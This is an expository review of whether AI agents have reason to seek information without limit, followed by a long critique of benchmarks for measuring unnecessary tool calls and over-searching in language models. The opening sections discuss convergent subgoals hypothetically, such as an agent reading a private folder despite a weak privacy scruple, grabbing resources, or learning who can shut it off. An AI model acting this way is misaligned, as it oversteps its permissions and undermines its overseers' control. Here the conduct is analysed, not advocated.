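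Defenders of the thesis can reply that scruples help only if they are strong enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend their theorem to an agent that cares somewhat about the region whose resources it could use. If the most it could lose there, by its own measure, is less than what the resources would gain it elsewhere, the agent still takes them under every optimal strategy. The same reasoning applies to information. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to an agent, and reading a private folder would raise its chance of being correct by 2 percentage points. If the agent values respecting the folder's privacy at 0.01, it reads the folder, because the expected gain of 0.02 is larger. Omohundro would add that nothing guarantees even a weak scruple, since a goal such as winning at chess includes no objection to theft or murder.

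Thorstad answers that such single-minded agents are a poor model of systems trained on large amounts of human text. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models don't take a badly specified goal literally. But mass murder is easy to reject in a conversation, and this answer is little evidence of how much weight a model gives to a minor moral concern during a long task. Minor concerns matter most when a model is gathering information, because each extra search usually does little harm.

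### How information differs from money and compute

Much of the worry about convergent subgoals comes from scarcity. If an agent takes a power station, nobody else can use it. Information can be copied, so an agent can read a page without taking it from anyone else. The agent can also use what it learned for any number of purposes at once, whereas in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model it can assign each unit of a resource to only one region at a time. Agents with different goals therefore have less reason to fight over information than over energy. But a betting tip loses its value once every bettor has heard it, and people can be harmed when someone else learns their secret.

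The usefulness of information also depends on the agent's goal. A hundred dollars would help the chess robot, the sand counter and the pi calculator, but a book of chess openings would help only the robot. All three have reason to look something up, but they would mostly look up different things. The main exceptions are facts about the agent's own position, such as how much computing power it has, who can switch it off and how others will judge its work. These facts help with almost any goal, which is presumably why self-modelling appears among Omohundro's original drives.

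Finally, more information usually stops being useful eventually. Once an agent has settled a question, further facts about it are worthless, and even before then, the remaining chance of error limits how much any search can be worth. Money and energy have no comparable limit for an agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Such an agent would also keep needing information, because it would face new questions with every factory it built.

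A single question can stay open for longer because real sources are fallible, so the chance of error shrinks without reaching zero. The wording of the task can also keep it open.

### An answer that must be certain

Suppose a user asks where a singer was born and tells the agent to be certain. There are two candidate towns, and the agent is 95% sure of one of them. It can consult independent sources, each of which is right nine times out of ten. The agent's confidence then grows as follows if every source agrees with it:

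| Agreeing sources | Chance that the answer is right |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.0% |
| 1 | 99.4% |
| 2 | 99.94% |
| 3 | 99.993% |

An agent whose only goal is to answer correctly needs only the first few rows of this table. If the first source disagrees, the agent's confidence falls to 68%, but it would change its answer only if a second source also disagreed. Consulting one source, and a second only if the first disagrees, raises its chance of being right from 95% to 98.1%. This is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth $1 and each source costs a cent. The first source will agree 86% of the time, and the agent should then stop, because its chance of error is below 1% and further information would be worth less than a cent.

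If the same agent gives up nothing by consulting sources, it has no reason to stop. A long enough run of disagreeing sources could overturn any answer, so there is always some tiny gain in continuing. Bostrom describes an agent like this in a footnote. Its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and after making them, it uses spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each test is worth far less than the one before, but the agent gives up nothing relevant by testing and has nothing better to do, so it keeps testing and acquiring more resources for the tests. An apparently modest goal therefore leads to unlimited acquisition, because the agent keeps seeking information about whether it has met the goal.

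How the instruction to be certain affects the amount of searching depends on how the agent interprets it. If it means at least 99.9% sure, two agreeing sources are enough. The agent must consult both, even though neither alone could change its answer, so it searches more than an agent that only wants to be right, but it can then stop. If it means 100% sure, no number of fallible sources is enough. An agent that treated every step towards certainty as progress would search forever, while one that realised certainty was impossible would have no reason to start.

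### A good enough answer by noon

Suppose the user wants a good enough answer by noon, and the agent takes "good enough" to mean 90% likely to be right. If the agent is already 95% sure, it can answer without searching. If it is only 60% sure, one agreeing source raises its confidence to 93%, and it can stop searching. Anything it learns after noon doesn't help with the task.

The deadline limits the search less than it seems to. If each search takes two minutes and the agent starts ten minutes before the deadline, it can run five in a row, or hundreds at once if it has the computing power. The deadline might even give it a reason to want more computing power. The limit on quality matters more because it removes the reason to keep searching.

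The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means accepting any plan that passes a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss it as a possible way to avoid convergent subgoals, but warn that it may not be safe, because an agent could pass the threshold by building a powerful second agent to do the job. Searching raises a milder version of the problem, because a plan with forty searches passes the 90% threshold just as a plan with one does, and a pure satisficer doesn't prefer either. To make it choose the shorter plan, its goal has to include a penalty for searching, though even a very small one is enough.

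### Which version predicts how much searching

Goal Realization is a claim about what would be useful, so it doesn't predict how much an agent will search. Predicting that requires Goal Pursuit and some account of the resources the agent uses to search. The prediction is modest for an agent that has a bounded question and uses resources on each search. Such an agent searches when the expected benefit justifies the resources, looks further when sources disagree, and stops well short of certainty. This version of the thesis has good support from decision theory and applies equally well to careful human researchers and AI systems.

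Searching without limit requires much stronger assumptions. The agent has to keep gaining from each search, either because its goal is open-ended or because it can always be a little surer of its answer, and that shrinking gain has to outweigh the resources the search uses. No other action can be more useful to the agent than searching. A reward based only on the outcome puts almost no penalty on searching during training, although a limit on the number of actions still gives the model a reason to finish. Whether an agent has reason to search without limit therefore depends on its particular goals and the resources each search uses, and most agents don't have such a reason.

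Neither version predicts a search that the agent knows can't help. No web page can show who will be president of the United States in 2075, so an agent that understood this would answer at once, however easy searching was and however much it wanted to be right. If a model searches anyway, either it has misjudged what the search could find or something other than the usefulness of information is causing the search.

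## What makes a tool call unnecessary, and how this is measured

The value of a search depends on what the model could expect before it searched, but researchers mostly see what happened afterwards. They therefore test whether a call was necessary by running the model again without a tool, or without one search, and seeing how the outcome changes. The tests differ in what they remove and what they compare, so the same call can count as necessary under one test and unnecessary under another.

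### Answering without any tools

The simplest test takes away every tool. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, gave models each question twice, once without tools and once with tools they were free to ignore. They define the tool overuse rate as

overuse rate = α × β

where α is the share of all questions that the model gets right without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway. If a model can answer 80 of 100 questions unaided and calls a tool on 40 of those 80, α is 0.8, β is 0.5 and the rate is 0.4.

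This rate rises with ability. A weaker model that can answer only 20 of the questions unaided, and calls a tool on 10 of those 20, has a rate of 0.1. Like the stronger model, it calls a tool on half the questions it could have answered, so β alone is a better measure of restraint. The rate also counts each question at most once, so a model that makes twenty unnecessary calls on a question scores the same as a model that makes one.

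A single correct answer may be a lucky guess, so Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, ran each model ten times without tools and treated a tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers were right. A model with a 50% chance of being right passes a single run half the time, but passes all ten only about once in a thousand. However, the stricter test more often classifies a tool as necessary when the model can usually answer without one. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of passing, so the test classifies a tool as necessary on 40% of such questions.

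Zeng and colleagues use a graded measure of knowledge, the model's average accuracy over 1,024 attempts at a question, and count an average above 0.8 as high knowledge. Near the bottom of that range, the model still gets almost one attempt in five wrong, so a tool call on such a question could easily be worth making. Their definition of overuse also includes calls to irrelevant tools, which are wasteful however little the model knows.

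All these tests measure necessity for a particular model. Cheng and colleagues found that the same question often needed a tool for one of their four models and not for another. Necessity also changes as a model learns. In a training run described in *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Researchers therefore have to remeasure each model version's knowledge boundary, the line between what it can answer reliably by itself and what it can't.

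A model can need a tool even when it has all the facts it needs. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a set of tasks built around three kinds of need: calculations too large to do reliably, facts the model may not have, and procedures with so many steps that the model is likely to make a mistake. For example, a model may know every rule of a programming language and still need an interpreter to trace twenty iterations of a loop.

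### Taking away one search

Tang and colleagues separate unnecessary searches, made when the model's own knowledge was enough, from redundant ones, made after it had already collected enough evidence. Finding either kind within a long answer requires testing individual steps, because tests on whole questions can't identify which of several searches wasn't needed.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, use the following procedure:

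1. A second model splits the transcript into steps.
2. The researchers cut the transcript at a search, keeping everything up to and including the reasoning that led to it.
3. They add a sentence in which the model undertakes to answer from its own knowledge, and the original model continues without searching.
4. The second model compares the new answer with the one the original model reached after searching. If the two are equivalent, the search counts as over-searching.

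The paper describes the flagged steps as ones the model could have answered correctly without searching. But the procedure checks only whether the model's answer is the same with and without the search, so it also flags searches that left a wrong answer unchanged.

Several of the same researchers replaced this test within months in *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the added sentence can clash with the model's reasoning and produce poor answers, and that regenerating from a long transcript is slow. Instead, they give the model only the search query, as a standalone question, and have a judge model compare the answer with the conclusion of the original step.

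The new *HiPRAG* test is faster, but it discards everything the model had already found. The *Search-R1* model, for example, repeated a query about a film. The *Search Wisely* procedure keeps the passage from the first query when it makes the model answer without the second, so it can flag the repeat. The *HiPRAG* procedure gives the model only the query, so it flags the repeat only if the model knew the answer from memory. It can therefore miss repeated searches, which are the most obvious kind of redundant search.

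The choice of substitute for the missing evidence also matters. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards a model in training for searches whose results help more than a substitute would. The trained model averaged 43.0% on seven sets of questions when the substitute was random passages, but 40.3% when nothing replaced the search results. The paper attributes the drop to the difference in length between the contexts with and without passages, which distorts the comparison.

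To measure under-searching, *Search Wisely* and *HiPRAG* both have a stronger model check the steps in which the agent didn't search, and count each wrong step as under-searching. The count includes errors that no search would have prevented, such as a slip in logic.

*Search Wisely* also compares the number of searches with the number of linked facts each question requires, according to its dataset. On one set of hard questions, the *Search-R1* model answered 31% correctly when the two numbers matched, but only 17% when it searched more. The extra searches might have made the model less accurate, but harder questions would also produce both more searches and more wrong answers. This comparison assumes that every query succeeds the first time, but a model that searches again after a failed query isn't necessarily over-searching.

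A search can also be useful because it makes a later search possible. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The question couldn't be answered from that passage alone, but the agent needed the name to write its next query.

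The researchers deleted each document their agent had read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search. They compared the final answer, the results of the next query and the number of turns. Of 23,322 documents, 35.7% didn't help a model that saw only the document and the question, but deleting them made the rest of the run worse. This share counts any net worsening, however small, so it probably includes some chance variation. Even so, it is a good reason to judge a search by replaying the run to the end.

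*Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search* (2026) does this for models that search with images. It starts two continuations from the same point, one that takes a second look and one that commits to an answer, and labels the pair by which one reaches the reference answer. Human raters who compared the continuations without seeing the label agreed with it in 83.3% of their judgments.

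### Where more searching stops helping

Xie and colleagues define over-searching for a whole dataset. They doubt that anyone can define it reliably for a single question, because a model may be right for the wrong reasons or switch between right and wrong answers as it reads. Under their definition, a model over-searches when its share of correct responses has stopped or nearly stopped rising while the resources it uses continue to grow. A correct response is a right answer to an answerable question or a refusal to answer an unanswerable one.

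OpenAI's o4-mini was tested with search limits from 0 to 19. Its overall accuracy rose from 57.4% with no search to 60.9% with up to three searches, and no higher limit improved on that. Accuracy on answerable questions kept improving until the limit reached about seven, but the model correctly refused fewer of the unanswerable ones. Overall accuracy levelled off at three partly because half the questions had no answer. With fewer unanswerable questions, it would have levelled off at a higher limit, so the result can't be used as a general limit on searches.

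Xie and colleagues also tested individual questions. For each one a model got right, they made the model answer after only some of its searches and found the smallest number that still gave a correct answer. Any searches beyond that number count as excess.

This test gives the model several chances to guess correctly. Suppose a model needs three searches, but has a 30% chance of guessing the answer at each earlier point, after zero, one and two searches. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In those cases, the test counts fewer than three searches as enough. The test also leaves out every question for which the model's final answer was wrong, and Xie and colleagues prefer a measure that covers the whole dataset.

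### Tokens Per Correctness

That measure is Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), the average amount of computation and searching behind each correct response:

TPC = Σ (*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*) ÷ number of correct responses

For each question, *g* is the number of tokens the model generates, *x* is the number of input tokens, including the retrieved passages, and *s* is the number of searches. The sum covers all questions, including those the model gets wrong. The weights convert everything into generated tokens, so one search counts the same as 500 generated tokens.

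Suppose a model answers a question with a 100-token prompt, first from memory and then with two searches that each return 1,000 tokens.

| | No search | Two searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated tokens | 200 | 600 |
| Input tokens × 0.25 | 100 × 0.25 = 25 | 2,100 × 0.25 = 525 |
| Searches × 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 225 | 2,125 |

If both answers are correct, the TPC is 225 without search and 2,125 with it. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 such questions right from memory and 99 right with two searches each. The TPC is then 22,500 ÷ 80 = 281 without search and 212,500 ÷ 99 = 2,146 with it. Xie and colleagues treat a rising TPC as a sign of over-searching, but here it rises more than sevenfold while search cuts the number of errors from 20 to 1. A more useful measure is the number of extra tokens per additional correct answer, which is 190,000 ÷ 19 = 10,000. Whether that is too many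 depends on the value of a correct answer.

The weight for searches also looks too low. Xie and colleagues derive it from prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million generated tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 generated tokens rather than 500. The answer with two searches would then count as about 17,800 tokens, and each additional correct response in the example would cost about 5.5 cents.

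TPC also includes the tokens a model generates while thinking, so it can rise without more searches. Without any search tool, o4-mini had a TPC of 722, while the non-reasoning model GPT-4o-mini had a TPC of 176. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high with search available, its TPC rose from 517 to 1,492, while overall accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.0%. They suggest that deeper reasoning may encourage over-searching. But the increase is only about 580 tokens per question, which could be one more search or a few extra paragraphs of thinking, and a direct count of searches would show which.

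Comparisons between experiments are risky too. In the paper's main comparison, o4-mini had a TPC of about 1,020 with a limit of ten searches, but in the experiment that varied the limit, its TPC was about 7,490 with a limit of nine.

### How much a search improves reliability

A search can leave an answer unchanged and still make it safer to rely on. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, published a method in October 2026 that tries to measure this. It begins with the model's uncertainty about the conclusion of a step:

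*U* = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the conclusion and *p* is the probability the model gave each token when writing it. *U* is about 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5.

To turn uncertainty into an estimated chance of being right, the researchers took 50,000 points at which a model had searched, sampled 32 conclusions at each without the search results, and had the conclusions judged for accuracy. They fitted a curve to the results. During training, they sample conclusions for each search both with and without the passages it returned, average the uncertainty in each case, and read the two reliabilities off the curve. The search's score is the difference:

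score = reliability with the passages − reliability without them

A search scores 0.25 if its passages raise reliability from 0.70 to 0.95, but only 0.01 if they raise it from 0.95 to 0.96. A search can score well even if the most likely conclusion is the same with and without the passages, whereas the *Search Wisely* and *HiPRAG* tests would usually flag such a search as unnecessary.

This method can fail when a model is sure of something false. The researchers fitted the curve to conclusions that the model wrote without the current passages, but they also applied it to conclusions written with them. A model that copies a name from a passage will usually give the name a high probability whether the passage is right or wrong, so a misleading page could get a high score. In 10,000 pairs of conclusions, larger gains in estimated reliability were associated with larger gains in judged accuracy.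 But the passages came from Wikipedia, which contains far fewer deliberately misleading pages than the open web.

The tests treat a search that confirms an already correct answer differently from a repeated query that returns the same passage.

| Test | Search that confirms a right answer | Exact repeat of a query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *SMART* | Overuse if the model is also right without tools | Makes no difference to the rate |
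| *Search Wisely* | Over-search | Over-search |
| *HiPRAG* | Over-search if the model knows the answer from memory | Over-search if the model knows the answer from memory |
| Fewest searches (Xie and colleagues) | Excess | Excess if the final answer is right |
| Reliability gain (Sun, Wu and Mao) | Credit if reliability rises | Little or no credit |

### Needless in hindsight or unreasonable beforehand

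Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without search. With one search per question it gets 99 right, because searching corrects all 20 wrong answers and makes one right answer wrong. The regeneration test counts 79% of the searches as redundant because they left a right answer unchanged, even though searching raised the score by 19 points.

If the model couldn't predict which of its answers from memory would be wrong, it couldn't skip only the unnecessary searches. For every question, it would have estimated an 80% chance of being right from memory and a 99% chance with a search. Under the value-of-information rule, it should then search every time, as long as the downside of a search is less than 0.19 of the value of a correct answer. All 79 flagged searches would therefore have been reasonable when the model made them, even though they proved unnecessary.

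Now suppose the model is sure of 60 answers, all of them right, and unsure of the other 40, of which 20 are right. Searching on every question corrects the 20 wrong answers as before and spoils one of the 60. The test again flags 79 searches as unnecessary, but now 59 of them are on questions the model was sure of, so it had no reason to search. The other 20 were reasonable, because the model had only a 50% chance of being right. If it had searched only when unsure, it would have got all 100 questions right with 40 searches.

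The test gives the same figure for both models, although only the second searched badly. It also does not count the second model's worst search as unnecessary, because that search changed the conclusion, from a right answer to a wrong one.

To judge whether a call was unreasonable, researchers need to know what the model could have known before making it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in *To Call or Not to Call* that their ideal policy has an unfair advantage, because each decision to use the tool is chosen using the results both with and without it. On their entity descriptions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.94 under the ideal policy.

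Some of that gap is luck, because GPT-5.5's answers were sampled randomly and can vary even when nothing else changes. If two attempts are independent and each has an 85% chance of being right, at least one is right 97.75% of the time, even if neither uses a tool. A model may therefore fall short of the hindsight score even if it made sensible decisions throughout.

A fairer test predicts, before the call, whether the model needs the tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models, recorded just before each began to answer, to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed the tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked the first higher 89% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among tasks of medium difficulty, where the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, this fell to 83% to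 91%. If such a classifier predicts little need for the tool and the model calls it anyway, the call may well have been unreasonable. But the model may not be able to use all the information that researchers can extract from its activations.

Some calls can be judged without such a prediction. Qian and colleagues gave the agent system AgentGPT mathematics problems that it could solve unaided, and it sometimes called a code-writing tool after it had already produced the answer. The repeated film query and the search for the president in 2075 are just as easy to judge.

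### Checks, citations and recent changes

Tests based on correctness undervalue searches made to verify an answer more than any other kind. If the answer was already right, a successful check leaves it unchanged and so looks redundant. Only checks that found an error would count as necessary, and a model can't know in advance which those will be. Researchers should instead judge checks as a group, by subtracting the number of right answers the checks spoiled from the number of wrong answers they corrected and comparing the result with the number of checks.

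A measure based on the most efficient successful attempt has the same problem. Tang and colleagues look for redundant searches by letting a model attempt a question several times and taking the fewest searches in any correct attempt as the number required. If one attempt guesses correctly after one search and another uses a second search to confirm its answer, the second search counts as redundant, which makes the careful attempt look worse than the lucky guess.

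Sun, Wu and Mao give an example of a useful second search. The task was to name the father of the performer of the album *Je dis aime*. Their model identified the performer, Matthieu Chedid, then searched again and confirmed that his father was Louis Chedid. A model trained with the *HiPRAG* method stopped searching once it had the performer's name. Its only search had also returned another singer, Thomas Dutronc, and it wrongly gave Dutronc's father as the answer.

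Citations raise a different problem because the user may have asked for them. A model may know a court's ruling from memory, but it can't honestly cite a page as support unless it has seen what the page says. A test that checks only the answer gives no credit for a source that the user can open. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu and colleagues also score descriptions for completeness and relevance, so a search that adds missing details can count as useful. To credit searches for sources, a test would have to require a supporting source as well as a correct answer. A model without search would then fail many questions that it can answer correctly.

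Searching for recent information is worthwhile because facts may have changed since the model's training. Qian and colleagues distinguish fast-changing facts, such as Apple's newest chip, from slow-changing ones, such as Tim Cook's connection with Apple. This distinction is a sensible guide, but a company can replace its chief executive suddenly, so even a slow-changing fact may be worth checking if a mistake would have serious consequences.

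Many of the tests couldn't detect the benefit of such a check. *Search Wisely* and *HiPRAG* both use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with models trained on much more recent text, so a search can't find new developments and may return information older than what the model already knows. Xie and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2025. Six models averaged 71.1% accuracy on answerable questions with the old copy and 71.4% with the new one, so the questions evidently depend very little on recent events. Hu and colleagues' questions about rapidly changing facts are better suited to showing the benefit.

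The right threshold also depends on the application. Xie and colleagues accept an early stop in casual conversation, where speed matters most, but consider longer searches justified in medical diagnosis if they make errors less likely. They think the idea of over-searching loses much of its meaning in legal research, which calls for exhaustive coverage. A lawyer who has to show that no later case overturned a ruling needs the searches that find nothing, because they are evidence that no such case exists.

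## How often reasoning models search or call tools without need

Published rates of unnecessary tool calls range from 0% to 100%, depending heavily on the model, the instructions about tool use, and the test. Many of the models that make unnecessary calls also skip calls they need, so counting only unnecessary calls misses some of their errors.

### The first counts

In 2025, Qian and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The overuse rate, the share of all problems that a model could solve without a tool but used one on anyway, was 66.2% for Llama and 30.3% for Mistral. Much of this gap arose because Llama could solve more of the problems without tools, about 82% compared with Mistral's 51%. Of the problems each model could solve without tools, Llama used a tool on roughly 80% and Mistral on roughly 60%.

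Llama made 2.5 calls per problem and Mistral made 3.6, with no obvious harm to accuracy. Llama's accuracy was 82.3% without tools and 83.2% with them, and Mistral's rose from 50.6% to 55.3%. On harder mathematics, GPT-4o-mini made 2.6 calls per problem and its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 54.5%. The larger GPT-4o made only 0.27 calls per problem, and its accuracy stayed at about 79%.

Qian and colleagues also gave 50 easy problems to two agent systems built on GPT models and told them to use tools only when necessary. AgentGPT made 16 tool calls and XAgent made 44. Of XAgent's calls, 35 were to its file system, and it habitually saved results it had no use for. Saving a file gathers no information, so at least some tool overuse is not information-seeking.

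None of the models in these tests was a reasoning model. In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, which their developers had trained to search, starting from the same seven-billion-parameter base model. On four sets of questions that require several linked facts, 27.7% of Search-R1's search steps were unnecessary, meaning the model reached the same answer without the search. The figure for R1-Searcher was 20.2%.

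R1-Searcher tended to search too little, while the *Search-R1* model, which had the same base and task, tended to search too much. When R1-Searcher didn't search, it got the step wrong 63% of the time, compared with 34% for the *Search-R1* model. Some of these errors were slips that no search would have caught, but the number of searches also suggests that R1-Searcher searched too little. On the hardest set, it made fewer searches than the question had linked facts 22% of the time, and more 11% of the time. For the *Search-R1* model, these figures were 9% and 51%.

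A model with a moderate overall share of unnecessary steps can also search on nearly every question it could answer from memory. Tang and colleagues took only the questions a model could answer without searching and counted how often it searched anyway. A model trained with StepSearch did so on 99.9% of them, and one trained with HiPRAG on 100%. Their own model, which they trained to avoid needless searches, still searched on 45.9%.

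### Questions that have no answer

Xie and colleagues compared how a search tool affects models' responses to answerable and unanswerable questions, using 1,188 questions split evenly between the two. Some of the unanswerable ones concern the future, some rest on a false premise (such as how many eggs tigers lay), and others omit essential information. Nine models answered first from memory and then with a tool that could search a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times.

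With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. The share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The rise of 24.0% and fall of 12.8% that Xie and colleagues emphasise are the same changes expressed as proportions.)

Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which declined 60.8% of the unanswerable questions from memory and only 27.5% with search. The average for the other eight models fell by about 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 did slightly better with search. That is a small effect for an automatic judge to detect, since a person who rechecked 100 of the judge's decisions about whether a model had declined agreed with 84 of them.

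Even without a search tool, the models were bad at declining to answer. They did worst on questions with missing context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where the user might mean the country or the US state. They declined or asked for clarification on 27.7% of these questions without search and 22.0% with it.

The content of the retrieved documents mattered more. When every document seemed to support some answer, the models correctly declined fewer than 20% of the unanswerable questions. When every document indicated that the question had no answer, they declined about 90% or more. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved, since people rarely publish pages about things that are unknown. A model that searches for an unknowable fact will therefore usually find documents that seem to bring it closer to an answer.

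Xie and colleagues counted excess searches separately from failures to decline. On questions that six of the models handled correctly, they averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70% more than needed, but only about one extra search for every four questions.

The same count is evidence against the claim in the paper's abstract that over-searching is more pronounced in reasoning models. The reasoning model o4-mini made 0.41 searches per question and needed 0.25. GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, made 0.83 and needed 0.47, so it had more than twice as many excess searches. The claim is based mainly on Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), which nearly tripled when o4-mini's reasoning effort rose from low to high, but extra thinking may account for much of that increase.

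Low averages can hide a few very long searches. Raising the limit on o4-mini's searches from seven to 19 increased TPC by 40%, from about 6,500 to 9,100, while overall accuracy slipped from 60.7% to 60.1%. Accuracy on answerable questions had peaked at the limit of seven. A higher limit only affects questions on which the model would otherwise have run out of searches, so on some questions o4-mini must have kept searching well past the point where it helped. Most of the models used the most resources on unanswerable questions that they tried to answer anyway.

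Telling the models that declining was a valid response raised the share of unanswerable questions they declined from 50.2% to 60.2% and reduced TPC by about a quarter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Some of the over-searching in the main test therefore happened because the prompt hadn't said the models could decline.

### Easy arithmetic with a code interpreter

Arithmetic gives a cleaner test of unnecessary tool use than web search does, because the answers don't change and no web page can mislead the model. Zeng and colleagues gave 16 models the GSM8K problems, first without tools and then with an optional Python interpreter. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools.

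The models made about 0.93 tool calls per easy problem and 1.03 per hard one. These figures average the means of three groups of models; a plain average of all 16 models gives 0.87 and 0.96. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models fail to judge when they need a tool. The number of calls varied far more between models than between easy and hard problems. GLM-4.6 made 0.09 calls per easy problem, while ReTool-32B, which was trained to reason with code, made 3.09.

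However, models do adjust to the kind of problem. Zeng and colleagues ran the same test on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The six commercial-scale models made 1.22 calls per problem on the AIME problems they found easy, compared with 0.53 on easy GSM8K problems. GPT-5.2 went from 0.10 on GSM8K to 1.33 on the AIME, so it evidently distinguishes between the two kinds of problem, even if it is poor at predicting which competition problems it can solve unaided.

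The paper's more surprising claim is that tools make models less accurate on easy problems. The table below adds overall accuracy on GSM8K, calculated from each group's results and number of problems.

| Model | Calls per easy problem | Accuracy on easy problems, without → with tool | Accuracy on all problems, without → with tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 95.3% → 91.5% |
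| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 95.2% → 90.2% | 89.2% → 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.86 | 98.0% → 86.5% | 85.2% → 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 96.3% → 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 99.2% → 97.6% | 96.1% → 94.6% |
| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 98.1% → 91.8% | 94.9% → 88.8% |

Part of the fall on easy problems may be regression to the mean. Zeng and colleagues used the same attempts to choose the easy problems and to measure accuracy on them without tools, so lucky successes both made a problem more likely to count as easy and raised the measured accuracy. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its accuracy averages 66% in the cases where it gets at least four of eight attempts right. On a second test, its accuracy would fall by almost 6 points on average even if nothing had changed.

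Luck of this kind makes the easy group look too good and the hard group look too bad, so it cancels out when the groups are combined. GLM-4.6's loss shrinks from 5.0 points on easy problems to 2.1 on all problems, and Gemini's from 11.5 to 2.2, though the combined figures also include any real help the tool gave on hard problems. GPT-5.2 still loses 3.8 points on all problems, so regression to the mean explains little of its loss.

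The tool calls can't easily explain the 4.3-point drop in accuracy either. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per problem, so it used the interpreter in at most one attempt in ten. To cause the whole drop, the calls would have had to make the model fail about 43% of the attempts that included one, even though it almost always gets this arithmetic right.

The hard problems show even more clearly that something else changed between the two tests. GLM-4.6's accuracy on them rose 28 points, from 26.1% to 54.5%, but it again made only 0.10 calls per problem. Even if every call had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the calls would account for only 10 of those points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 45 points with 0.33 calls per problem, so at least 12 points of its gain must also have had another cause.

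Scoring errors are one likely cause. Without tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed most attempts on 959 of the 1,319 problems, while the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B did so on only 227. The automatic check probably rejected correct answers because of their format, since Haiku is unlikely to be that bad at grade-school arithmetic. Gemini 3's large gain on hard problems may have the same cause, since it had 196 such problems, compared with 85 for Qwen2.5-7B. Instructions that came with the tool may have changed how the models formatted their answers.

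If so, some problems labeled "hard" were easy ones with badly scored answers, and the difference in the number of calls between easy and hard problems would also look smaller than it was. The counts are still good evidence that many models run code for sums they can do reliably, but the evidence that those calls made the answers worse is much weaker.

Zeng and colleagues also tested models on requests for which every available tool was irrelevant. The strongest models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time, and open models did so 62.5% of the time. This result doesn't depend on sorting problems into easy and hard.

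### Calls that models should have made

Models often fail to use a tool when they need one, which a simple preference for tools would not explain. Cheng and colleagues tested four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and on 817 factual questions with a search tool. They counted a tool as needed for a problem or question if the model got at least one of ten attempts wrong without it. Their counts give the following rates.

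| Model | Used calculator when needed | Used calculator when not needed | Searched when needed | Searched when not needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

Three of the four models skipped the calculator on 70% to 75% of the problems where they needed it. Llama-3.2-3B used it more often on problems it could solve reliably than on problems where it needed it. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator but underused search. The definition of need is so strict that some of the skipped calls may have been sensible. Tool use also partly matched need, since in six of the eight comparisons the models used a tool about one and a half to two times as often when they needed it.

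*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 larger and more recent models, including Grok-4.3, GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,000 professional tasks in fields such as finance and medicine. A quarter of the tasks needed no tool. Seventeen of the models called a tool on at most 1.6% of these tasks, and most of the 17 never did. But all 19 models failed to call a tool on 12% to 29% of the tasks that needed one.

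The two exceptions were Llama-3.1-70B, which made unnecessary calls on 78% of the tasks that needed no tool, and Llama-3.1-8B, which made them on 98%. The 8B model also had the 66.2% overuse rate in Qian and colleagues' test, which means that this well-known early figure comes from a model that calls tools unusually often. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B and made no unnecessary calls.

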